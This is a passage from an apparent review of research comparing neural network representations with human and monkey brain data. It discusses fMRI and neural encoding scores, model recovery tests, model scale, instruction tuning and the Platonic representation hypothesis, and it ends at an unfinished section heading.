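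Parra also found that removing word position information from the text models lowered their brain scores by up to 0.4, and interprets this as evidence that linguistic structure matters. Feghhi and colleagues' results suggest that the scores may have dropped for another reason, since position can predict brain activity without any understanding of a sentence. Removing position information from a model trained with it probably also disrupts much of the model's other processing.

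In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided the leak by holding out whole scanning runs of about ten minutes. They used fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. They compared their main model, multilingual BERT (mBERT), with FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, as GloVe does.

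mBERT predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages, including areas outside the usual language network. This is good evidence that the effect is real and not specific to English. It was also very small. The highest average correlation for any large-scale brain network was 0.038, or about 0.1% of the variance, though Yang and colleagues did not divide by a noise ceiling. The scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex, an early stage in the processing of sound, so speech rate may account for some of the effect.

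FastText predicted brain activity as well as mBERT or better in every language. The two models also differ in their training and vocabulary, so this result does not show that context is irrelevant. Yang and colleagues compared layers within mBERT, using the English recordings, and found that context helped in only some brain regions. The last layer explained activity that the input layer did not in 46 of 416 regions, while the input layer explained nothing unique in any region.

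The design may also have understated the importance of context, because *The Little Prince* is a simple story and mBERT received only one sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier ECoG study, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), in which GPT-2's contextual vectors predicted activity at more electrodes than fixed word vectors did, although fixed vectors still predicted activity at many.

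Yang and colleagues also tested whether models and brains process language through the same sequence of stages. Several earlier studies had reported that deeper layers best predict brain areas that handle more complex processing. In their data, when layers were compared in pairs, most predicted most regions about equally well, even though the representations changed from layer to layer. Some regions had a consistent best layer within a language, but these patterns were almost unrelated across languages. GPT-2 gave similar results in English. Mistral, a newer and larger model, showed clearer differences between layers, but only in some areas, and the differences did not follow the expected order. fMRI may be too slow to detect such a sequence, and some studies using ECoG and MEG have found one.

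Finally, they tested whether a layer's ability to predict words explains its brain score. For each layer of mBERT, they measured surprisal, which is high when the layer gives a low probability to the word that actually appears. If it did, layers with lower surprisal should have had higher brain scores. Surprisal fell steadily through the network and dropped sharply at the last layer, but brain scores followed a different pattern. A measure of how far each layer compresses information did not match the brain scores either.

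This is compatible with the finding that improbable sentences produce stronger responses. The brain may well react to surprising words, and may even predict them, but that would not show that Schrimpf and colleagues were right to infer in 2021 that language models match the brain because both learned to predict words. If fixed word vectors can predict brain activity as well as a transformer can, a simpler explanation is that the models and the brain both represent what words mean.

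## What a high score leaves undecided

Fixed word vectors and a transformer process language very differently, yet they predicted the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince* about equally well. At least one of them must work differently from the brain, and nobody could tell which from the scores. When researchers take a high score as a sign that a model works like the brain, their reasoning is roughly this:

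1. A model that worked like the brain would score highly.
2. This model scores highly.
3. Models that worked differently would score lower.
4. So this model probably works like the brain.

It is reasonable to expect a brain-like model to score highly if researchers allow for some adjustment. Avitan and Golan, in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, think that even a network that processed pictures much as people do would be unlikely to match human representations completely without fitting. Researchers therefore often fit a linear transformation before they calculate the score. But fitting helps every model, including those that work differently, so those models become less likely to score lower than a brain-like one.

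A high score is weak evidence that a model works like the brain if many models that work differently also score highly. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models work like the brain, and that 9 of those 10 score highly. If 9 of the other 90 also score highly, a high-scoring model has a 50% chance of working like the brain. If 72 of the other 90 score highly, the chance is 9 in 81, or about 11%, barely above the 10% chance before testing.

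Some models score well even though they plainly work differently from the brain. Language models given only the captions of photographs can predict activity in the visual cortex of people looking at those photographs. This led some researchers to suggest that human visual cortex is partly aligned with language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared predictions for four people and six rhesus macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and found markedly similar patterns in the two species, although macaques have no language. A more likely explanation is that captions describe what is in a picture, and the later visual areas of both species respond to that content.

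### Recovering a known model

Nobody knows exactly how people represent a photograph, so researchers cannot check whether the best-scoring model is the right one. In a model recovery test, they replace the people with a model, which means they know the right answer in advance. Avitan and Golan did this with 20 vision models and the odd-one-out task:

1. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS.
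2. They picked one of the fitted models to stand in for people, and had it make choices on a set of triplets.
3. They fitted all 20 models from scratch to some of these choices, including the model that had made them.
4. They checked which model best predicted the choices for images left out of the fitting.

They repeated this with every model as the stand-in and with 30 random samples, which made 600 simulations for each amount of data.

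The stand-in had to be as inconsistent as people are, or the test would have been too easy. It therefore chose at random, with probabilities that depended on its similarities (s). For a dog, a cat and a car:

P(car is odd one out) = e^(s(dog,cat)/T) / (e^(s(dog,cat)/T) + e^(s(dog,car)/T) + e^(s(cat,car)/T))

T is a temperature that controls how random the choices are. If the dog and cat have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs 1, the model picks the car 79% of the time when T = 1, but only 58% when T = 2. Avitan and Golan adjusted T for each model until its choices varied as much as people's.

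Guessing would have identified the right model in 5% of simulations. The right model came first in less than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, and in less than half with 100,000. The success rate then levelled off and was still below 80% with 4.2 million triplets, nearly as many as in the whole human dataset.

A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 often predicted another model's choices better than that model did. Four of the 20 models ranked below second, on average, at predicting their own choices. The number of adjustable weights does not seem to explain these mistakes, since reducing every model to 500 features did not improve recovery. The models that were hardest to recover tended to be those whose similarities had changed most during the fitting to human data. After so much fitting, a model's predictions may depend more on the human choices than on the original network.

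Researchers often want to know which kind of model is more human-like, rather than which single model, but identifying the kind was not much easier. When Avitan and Golan added ten models, most of them trained on images with text, recovery dropped to about 70%. Even with 4.2 million triplets, the winning model matched the correct one's type of training in only 73.7% of simulations, and its type of architecture in 70.3%.

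They also varied how freely the models could adjust, from the original activations with no fitting, through simple changes such as giving each unit a single new weight, to any linear transformation. More freedom made the models better at predicting people's choices but made the right model harder to identify. With full freedom, several models came close to the noise ceiling on the real human choices, and none was significantly better than all the others.

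A recovery rate near 80% is far better than chance, so the scores help identify the right model. The results also depend on the set of models, and they may not apply to brain recordings, which provide many continuous measurements for each picture instead of a single choice. But the test always included the right model among the candidates, and in that respect it was easier than a real experiment, which compares networks with a brain that none of them fully matches.

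### Backgrounds and texture

Researchers can test what a score based on brain data depends on by changing the pictures. Malhotra and Bowers did this with monkey recordings from Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict activity in IT cortex. The pictures showed objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and the benchmark's designers intended the score to reflect how the brain recognises objects.

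Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual regression, then tested it on 168 pairs of pictures. In the control condition, the network received the picture the monkey had seen. In the other condition, it received a picture of the same object from the same viewpoint, but on a different background. Changing the background cut the variance explained by more than half in the four networks they tested, which suggests that the predictions did not depend mainly on the object.

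This shows that a good part of the score had nothing to do with recognising objects, so a network could rank highly on the benchmark without recognising objects as monkeys do. It does not show that the networks are unlike IT cortex, because the regression could only use the background to predict a neuron's response if that response also varied with the background.

Texture might explain some of what remained, because the object kept its texture when the background changed. Malhotra and Bowers suggest that texture could be a confound here, as it can be in RSA, but they did not test this.

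In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) described each texture by its Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of a network's features occurs together across an image, regardless of where they occur. They measured how well these descriptions captured what people perceive in textures. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better than the rest. High scores therefore do not seem to come from representing texture as people do, although texture features unlike ours could still help a regression predict neural responses. The result also means that a good score on one aspect of vision may not carry over to another.

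### Patterns across brain regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* tested 47 vision models on brain scans of ten people, who each watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The highest-scoring models had little in common. They included two versions of CLIP, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, and Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns from unlabelled video. For most brain regions, several models were effectively tied, meaning their average scores fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best model's score.

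When the researchers used linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. In 2025, Feather and colleagues had proposed this as the standard for calling a model brain-like, and named it the "NeuroAI Turing Test". But one person's scans are noisy, so this is a fairly weak standard. The average of the other nine people's scans predicted the tenth person's brain activity much better.

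The stricter test in *Only Brains Align with Brains* uses the relations between brain regions. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds to simple features such as edges, and later areas respond to more complex ones. A good model of V1 should therefore match V1 well and later areas less well. The list of a model's scores across all the regions is its alignment pattern. Here is an invented example:

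| | V1 | V2 | Motion area | Face area | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The two models have the same score on V1, but only model A resembles V1 in how it relates to the other regions. Model B is useful for predicting all the regions but does not closely resemble any one of them.

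In the real data, each region had a characteristic pattern that was very similar across people. None of the models reproduced these patterns as well as other people's brains did. Models that tied on a single region often had very different patterns, and the V-JEPA models, which had the highest scores overall, did badly on most regions. For most regions, few models passed both tests.

The patterns also had some basis in anatomy, since they resembled the nerve-fibre connections between regions measured in 1,065 other people, though the resemblance was above chance in only six of the 19 regions. Part of the gap between models and people may have little to do with vision. Two people watching the same clip may pay attention to the same moments, which could make their brain activity more alike in ways no vision model is designed to reproduce. But shared attention would not explain why models with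 equal scores differed so much from each other.

### Predicting the model from the brain

An encoding model can also miss a mismatch because it only predicts the brain from the network, not the network from the brain. Suppose a network has ten units, two of which match neurons in IT cortex perfectly, while the other eight respond to things that those neurons do not respond to. A regression from the network to the brain gives the eight units weights of zero and predicts every neuron perfectly, but a regression from the brain to the network would predict only two of the ten units.

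Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tried the second direction with recordings from macaques. They used 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and 300 in other styles, including outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The final paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

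Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in neural responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar compared one monkey with another, prediction worked about equally well in both directions, so the asymmetry is not simply a feature of recordings from monkeys. The units that the neurons could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour, which suggests that the others represent something people don't use. However, electrodes sample only a small part of IT cortex, so some of the unpredictable units might have counterparts among unrecorded neurons. The comparison between monkeys cannot fully rule this out, because it also relied on small samples of neurons.

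Evidence from fMRI also suggests that regression can predict the brain's face area well without using a network's own face units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that category-selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places.

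The asymmetry depends on training. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained self-supervised networks with an extra term that controls how variance is spread across the dimensions of a layer. They assumed the variance along the i-th largest dimension is roughly proportional to i^(−α). The tenth dimension then has 10% of the first dimension's variance when α = 1, but only about 3% when α = 1.5, which leaves most of the variance in a few dimensions.

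In the networks with the highest α, neurons explained 29% of the variance in the units, compared with 12% in the ordinary network. Kostousov and colleagues combined the two directions in a single score, where F is how well the network predicts the brain and R is how well the brain predicts the network:

combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

This rose from about 20% to 31%. The paper describes the loss in F as modest, but the formula implies that F fell from around half of the variance or more to about a third. R may also have improved simply because the network varies along fewer dimensions, which leaves less for the neurons to predict. If every unit carried the same signal and one neuron tracked it, R would be perfect even though the network would represent almost nothing. A high score in the reverse direction is therefore no better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high score in the usual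 direction, unless the network also predicts the brain well.

### Tools and mechanistic models

Benchmark scores can still rank models usefully even if they do not single out the right one. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* looked at 162 models and found that some of the dimensions they use to represent objects recur across many architectures and kinds of training. Models with more of these shared dimensions predicted macaque IT activity better (r = 0.74). A relationship that strong would be unlikely if the scores were meaningless.

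It is less clear that the relationship means networks and brains work the same way. The paper suggests that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world, which shapes both. *Only Brains Align with Brains* similarly argues that brains and networks may share general-purpose features suited to natural images but use them differently to solve a task. If so, almost any competent vision model should get a moderate score.

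Benchmarks can also include stricter tests, such as cross-region patterns and reverse prediction, which may help researchers improve models as well as criticise them. The abstract of a talk on this work, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task predicted the brain better but were harder to predict from it, while training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both directions. It also describes artificial networks as the strongest mechanistic hypotheses of brain function available, which seems compatible with the criticisms because the strongest available hypothesis can still be wrong.

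A good predictor is useful even if it works nothing like the brain. A tide table gives a ship's captain the depth of a harbour without describing how water moves. A brain-computer interface needs accurate predictions, whatever produces them. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* (2025) reports that Martin Schrimpf, who led the 2021 comparison of 43 language models, is building models that can be used to influence high-level brain activity. The sentences that drove or suppressed activity in people's language networks are an example of what such models can do.

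A model that predicts neural responses well may not be good at controlling them, so anyone who wants to use it for control has to test that separately. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that models which accurately predict visual neurons vary dramatically in how well they can generate images that control those neurons.

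*Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes between using a model as a tool and using it as a mechanistic model. A tool only needs to predict well, so the usual scores may be enough to choose one, but a mechanistic model has to compute in a similar way to the brain, which requires stronger evidence. For example, a tide table would become useless if engineers built a barrier across the harbour, while a model of how the water moves could be run again with the barrier included. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that to explain how a system such as the brain works, researchers have to manipulate its parts and see which predictions still hold.

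Networks are easier to experiment on than brains because researchers can alter any part of them. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes using them as biologists use fruit flies, which are useful to study despite their differences from humans. Such experiments produce hypotheses about the brain that researchers still have to test on brains. A network may also resemble the brain in one mechanism but not in another. The activations of trained networks map reliably onto the sequence of visual areas in the cortex, but *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports a mismatch for the error signals that networks learn from. A network could therefore have representations like the brain's but have learned them in a different way.

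### How the neurons are organised

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual similarity scores leave out what individual neurons are doing, which any claim about shared computation should include. RSA and CKA summarise the activity of a whole population, but a few neurons can dominate the summary. Suppose that 10 neurons out of 1,000 have responses to a dog and a car that differ by 10 units each, while the responses of the other 990 differ by only 0.1. The squared distance between the two patterns is 1,000 + 9.9, so 1% of the neurons account for 99% of it. Another brain area could have the same 10 neurons and 990 entirely different ones, and RSA would barely detect the difference.

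Bertram and colleagues report that small, unrepresentative groups of neurons could reproduce the results of the full population, both in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex and in several artificial networks. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and used the training objective to change how the units were organised, but the usual scores stayed the same.

Bertram and colleagues also propose comparing "encoding manifolds". Each point in an encoding manifold is a neuron, rather than a stimulus as in RSA, and two neurons are close together if they respond to similar stimuli in a similar way over time. The overall shape shows how functions are divided among the neurons. Neurons in the retina form separate clusters that correspond to distinct cell types, while those in the mouse primary visual cortex form a continuum. To compare two populations, Bertram and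 colleagues match their neurons using the Gromov-Wasserstein method, which Takahashi and colleagues used to match objects without labels.

Under this proposal, a network would have to resemble a brain area both in which stimuli it treats as similar and in how it divides work among its units. This much more demanding standard requires recordings from many individual neurons, which rules out fMRI. It also assumes that this division is part of the computation. Someone who thinks two networks compute the same thing whenever one is a rotation of the other would reject that assumption and see no fault in a measure that ignores rotation.

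Encoding manifolds also describe only how neurons respond to a chosen set of stimuli. Two populations could have the same manifold even if silencing a cluster of neurons impaired recognition in one and made no difference in the other. Researchers would have to silence the neurons to detect that difference.

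## How scale and training change the results

Whether larger language models match people more closely depends on the measure. The 2021 comparison of 43 language models suggested that a model becomes more brain-like as it gets better at predicting words, which would favor the much larger models built since then. Larger models do predict brain scans better on the usual score, but most of that gain disappears when researchers control for the length of the models' vectors. Larger models are also worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

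### Brain scores and model size

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that size helps. The researchers used scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They built encoding models from the activations of OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, using versions with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (learned weights).

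Scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about 4.4% of the smallest model's score. If the smallest model's average correlation were 0.100, a model ten times larger would score about 0.104 and one a hundred times larger about 0.109. At that rate, going from 125 million to 30 billion parameters adds about 10%, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as roughly 15%. Fitting the regression with brain data from ten times as many stories raised the smallest model's score by 122%, far more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

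Above about 30 billion parameters, scores stopped rising. Antonello and colleagues suspect a statistical cause. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so their regression uses each activation at four different delays, which quadruples the number of weights. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 units in a layer, so the regression needs 28,672 weights per voxel. The next larger model has 9,216 units, which raises the number to 36,864. The scans provided about 33,000 time points, so for the largest models the regression had more weights per voxel than time points to fit them.

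Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories and found a plateau at a much smaller model size. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average brain score, 0.07 above the smallest model's. Setting half of the 3-billion model's weights to zero lowered its normalised score only from 0.92 to 0.91. In general, compressing models made them worse at tests of grammar and discourse but barely changed their brain scores.

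Oota and colleagues conclude that about 3 billion parameters are enough. But they fitted each regression to only 3,737 scans, about a ninth as many as in the podcast study. If the plateau at 30 billion parameters came from a shortage of brain data, a smaller dataset should produce a plateau at a smaller model size. Three billion parameters may therefore not be enough for a larger dataset.

### Controlling for the length of the vectors

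Larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a regression more features to work with. Even random features can help, because an untrained network mixes each word with the words before it, so its activations retain some information about the sequence that a regression can use. Engineers exploit this in reservoir computing, where they leave a large network random and train only a simple output layer.

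Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested how much of the benefit of size comes from this effect, using two fMRI datasets and three reading-time datasets. They first reproduced the usual result with 25 models from five families. Larger models made better predictions on three of the five datasets, with no significant trend on the other two.

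The next test used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, so each trained model could be compared with an untrained one that had the same architecture and vector length. Larger untrained models also made better predictions than smaller ones on every dataset except one of the fMRI sets, where the trend appeared only in an early layer.

Training added less to the alignment score as the models grew, and on most datasets its contribution reached zero at a few billion parameters. Suppose a small model scores 0.04 before training and 0.10 after, while a large one scores 0.11 before and 0.12 after. The large model has the higher final score, but training added 0.06 to the small model's score and only 0.01 to the large one's.

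The finding is that training adds less to the predictions of larger models, although the paper's title says that larger models predict human data "more poorly" under this control. Training could add less even if larger models represented language in a more human way. For example, if the trained and untrained scores both approach the noise ceiling, the gap between them has to shrink. One of the fMRI sets also had only about 200 to 300 training sentences per person for vectors of up to 5,120 numbers, which leaves little chance of detecting what training adds.

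In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a different control, selecting the same number of units from every model with the method neuroscientists use to locate a person's language areas. Lin and colleagues report that the fit to human data then neither rose nor fell with model size. This control does not depend on untrained models, so it avoids the problem of the shrinking gap. Larger models' higher brain scores therefore seem to come partly from their longer vectors, and the evidence for any further benefit from size seems weak.

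### Why larger models predict reading times worse

People read unexpected words more slowly. To predict reading times, researchers often use a model's surprisal for each word:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Some researchers expected models that predict text better to predict reading times better too, which is called the quality-power hypothesis. Lin and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Oh and Schuler (2023), which found that large models that predict text better predict reading times worse.

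Large models probably predict reading times worse than small ones because their training text covers more facts than readers know. Suppose a news story mentions an obscure politician by her full name. A reader doesn't expect the surname and slows down. A small model gives the surname a surprisal of 10 bits, which correctly predicts the slowdown. A large model trained on many articles about her predicts the surname better, giving it a surprisal of 2 bits, and so wrongly predicts no slowdown.

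Vector length cannot explain this result, because surprisal is a single number per word whatever the size of the model. In the first experiment by Lin and colleagues, whole vectors from larger models predicted two of the three sets of reading times better than those from smaller models did. A larger model's activations can therefore be more useful for predicting reading times even when its surprisal is less useful.

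### Training time and training language

Brain scores generally rise as a model learns. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, followed four Pythia models through 19 stages of training. They compared the models with Tuckute and colleagues' fMRI recordings of people reading short sentences, and scores rose in every language area they examined.

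Liu and colleagues also measured the curvature of the path a sentence traces through a model's representation space. Each word's vector is a point on the path, and curvature is the average angle of the turns between points. In the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, brain scores rose as the paths became straighter, and the correlation between curvature and brain score across training was about −0.93. The correlation remained after controlling for training time in that model, but not reliably in the two smallest. Straighter paths might help make a model brain-like, or both changes might result from something else the model learns.

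Much of the gain from training comes early. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies, describe work by Hosseini and colleagues (2024) on models trained on 100 million words, an amount a child could plausibly hear. These models matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions of words. More text continued to improve their word prediction but not their match with the brain.

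The language of the text makes a large difference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, whose text was about 55% Chinese. The two models have the same size and architecture. Guo and colleagues used the recordings of English, Mandarin and French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, and divided each score by its noise ceiling:

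| Model | English speakers | Mandarin speakers | French speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A different laboratory scanned each group, which could make scores higher for one language than another. But that would affect every model in the same direction, so it cannot explain why one model did best with English speakers and the other with Mandarin speakers.

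The sizes of the scores are less certain. Yang and colleagues analysed the same recordings and found that mBERT's average correlation did not exceed 0.038 in any large-scale brain network. Guo and colleagues, who averaged over selected language areas, report 0.172 for English speakers before dividing by the noise ceiling. The two studies also prepared their data differently, but a gap this large needs an explanation. The reversal between the two 7-billion-parameter models is stronger evidence than any single score in the table.

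### Does instruction tuning make models more brain-like?

Developers usually train a language model further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's preferences. Studies disagree about whether this instruction tuning makes the model more brain-like.

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, found the most consistent gains. They compared 23 open models with fMRI scans of five people from the Pereira experiments, using RSA on the average of all the word vectors in each model's final layer. Of 14 tuned models, 13 scored higher than the model they were built from. With tuning, the correlation between the human and model matrices rose from 0.221 to 0.241 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 and from 0.257 to 0.276 for the 70-billion version. Larger models also scored higher in this study, but the tuned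 7-billion version beat the untuned 13-billion one, which scored 0.234.

The evidence from regression is less consistent. According to the review by López-Cardona and colleagues, Aw and colleagues found that tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6%. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models with their untuned versions, using brain recordings of Mandarin speakers and each model's best layer. Tuning improved the models' performance on a test of sentence understanding, but the gain in brain scores was not quite significant. The paper's conclusion describes that gain more confidently.

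Five pairs of models are too few to settle the question. A permutation test that swaps "tuned" and "untuned" within each pair has only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and the next smallest is 0.063. If Lei and colleagues used this test for brain scores, as they did for performance, almost any exception to the pattern would have made the result non-significant.

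Gao and colleagues, also covered by the review, found no significant benefit from tuning when they compared models of the same size. A likely reason they disagree with Ren and colleagues is that they predicted brain activity from attention weights, which record how strongly a model links each word to the others, rather than from activations. Model size does not explain the disagreement, because Ren and colleagues also compared tuned and untuned models of the same size.

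The choice of layer and score could also explain why RSA shows clearer gains than regression. Tuning may mostly change how strongly a model expresses features it already has, especially in the final layer, where it prepares its output. RSA would detect that change, but it would have little effect on a regression score, as in the mouse and elephant example. Choosing each model's best layer could also hide a change confined to the last one. The main evidence against this explanation is the 6% gain that Aw and colleagues found, but some of their data came from the Pereira recordings, where shuffling sentences can inflate scores.

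On this reading, instruction tuning makes the geometry of the final layer slightly more brain-like, but probably adds little information that predicts brain activity. The type of tuning may also matter. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that one tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was more brain-like than the original, while a tuned version of Gemma-2-9B was less so. In each pair, the more brain-like version also did better on language benchmarks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same pairs of models with both measures, at every layer, on passages not used for fitting.

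### Vision models

Results for vision are just as mixed. The number of parameters had no visible effect on how well networks matched human odd-one-out choices, but networks trained on more images made errors that were more like people's.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match with neural recordings levelled off. In *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex*, Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported that recent, highly accurate image classifiers predicted activity in monkey IT cortex less well than some earlier, less accurate ones.

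Shen and colleagues used CKA to compare every layer of 630 networks, 594 of them vision models, with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. Among the vision models, accuracy on ImageNet had a positive correlation of 0.53 with brain alignment, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation in alignment between models. The relationship held for both small and large networks.

These findings do not necessarily conflict. Linsley and colleagues compared the most accurate networks with monkey neurons, while Shen and colleagues included many weaker networks and used human fMRI. Improving a poor classifier could make it more brain-like, even if improving an already good one does not. The choice of measure could also matter.

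For the 36 language models in the study, the correlation between benchmark performance and brain alignment was much higher, at 0.89. However, these models read captions while the people looked at the photographs, so, as the macaque study suggested, the result is weak evidence about how people process language. Many of the models also belong to the same few families, so they are not independent examples.

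The table brings together the main results on growth, including two from the earlier comparisons of odd-one-out choices and errors.

| Measure | What grows | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI brain score, podcasts | Parameters, 125 million to 175 billion | Up about 4.4% per tenfold increase, flat above 30 billion | Antonello and colleagues, 2023 |
| fMRI brain score, stories | Parameters, 1 to 14 billion | Up to 3 billion, then roughly flat | Oota and colleagues, 2026 |
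| Gain from training, fMRI and reading times | Parameters | Down, reaching zero on most datasets | Lin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Fit to human data with a fixed number of units | Parameters | No trend | AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025 |
| RSA with fMRI, final layer | Parameters, 7 to 70 billion | Up | Ren and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reading times predicted from surprisal | Parameters and accuracy at predicting words | Down among large models | Oh and Schuler, 2023 |
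| fMRI brain score | Training text, from 100 million words to billions | Nearly flat | Hosseini and colleagues, 2024 |
| fMRI brain score, short sentences | Training time | Up | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| CKA with fMRI, language models reading captions | Training time | Up, then roughly flat after about 10% of training | Shen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Match with primate neurons, vision | Parameters and data | Up, then flat | Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024 |
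| Prediction of monkey IT cortex | Accuracy on ImageNet | Down among the most accurate networks | Linsley and colleagues, 2023 |
| Odd-one-out choices | Parameters | No visible effect | Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2022 |
| Error consistency, vision | Training data | Up | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks have different architectures, tasks and kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing the same scene are like two shadows of it. A network trained on images and one trained on text might both come to represent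 the scene itself.

López-Cardona and colleagues explain that the argument has two main parts. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens with scale.

To test for convergence, Huh and colleagues checked whether the same items are close neighbours in two networks. If the ten photographs nearest to a photograph of a dog in an image model include three whose captions are among the ten nearest to the dog's caption in a language model, the two models' agreement on that item is 0.3. More capable models agreed more, even when one processed images and the other text. But agreement between image and language models was no more than about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

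One objection to the convergence hypothesis is that networks may converge because developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar data. The *Little Prince* results fit this objection. The story is the same in every language, so if LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B had converged on its content, they should have predicted English and Mandarin speakers about equally well, but they did not. A defender could reply that the hypothesis concerns models with broad training, and that XLM-R, which learned from many languages, did predict all three groups about equally well. That would support convergence among broadly trained models, but it would also make the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure could be blamed on narrow training.

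López-Cardona and colleagues extended the hypothesis to the brain. If networks converge on a model of reality, and the brain represents the same reality, then larger models, and models trained on more tasks or more kinds of data, should be more brain-like. They conclude in their review that recent studies support this, but they weigh the studies qualitatively, and some are evidence against it, including the vector-length control. In another of these, Meek and colleagues found that neither training on moral reasoning nor training on fMRI data consistently made models more brain-like.

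Shen and colleagues argue for a similar idea, which they compare to camera-like eyes evolving in both vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. They also found that brain alignment rises before performance does. In the Pythia models, alignment was roughly stable after about 10% of training, when scores on two language benchmarks had reached only about half their final level. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability.

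The fact that models form human-like representations early in training does not show that these are necessary for later performance. A model could learn early which words concern food or animals, which would be enough to raise its alignment, and then learn other things that matter more for the benchmarks. To show that the early representations are necessary, researchers would have to prevent a model from forming them and see whether its performance suffered. The result can also be read as evidence against continued convergence, since the models improved a great deal after their alignment had stopped rising.

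Even strong evidence that networks are becoming more like one another would not show that they are becoming more like people. They could become almost identical and still differ from people as much as they do now. In the 2020 study of errors, the networks' mistakes were much more like one another's than like people's.

Extending the hypothesis from networks to people also assumes that networks are approaching the brain's model of reality. Human representations reflect what our senses can detect, how much we can remember and what we need to do. A network that captured the statistics of text perfectly would predict words better than any reader, including words that readers don't expect. The reading-time results suggest that this has already begun. If the hypothesis is right, a network may become more like people as it approaches human performance on a task, and less like them after it exceeds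 that level.

### Which models researchers have measured

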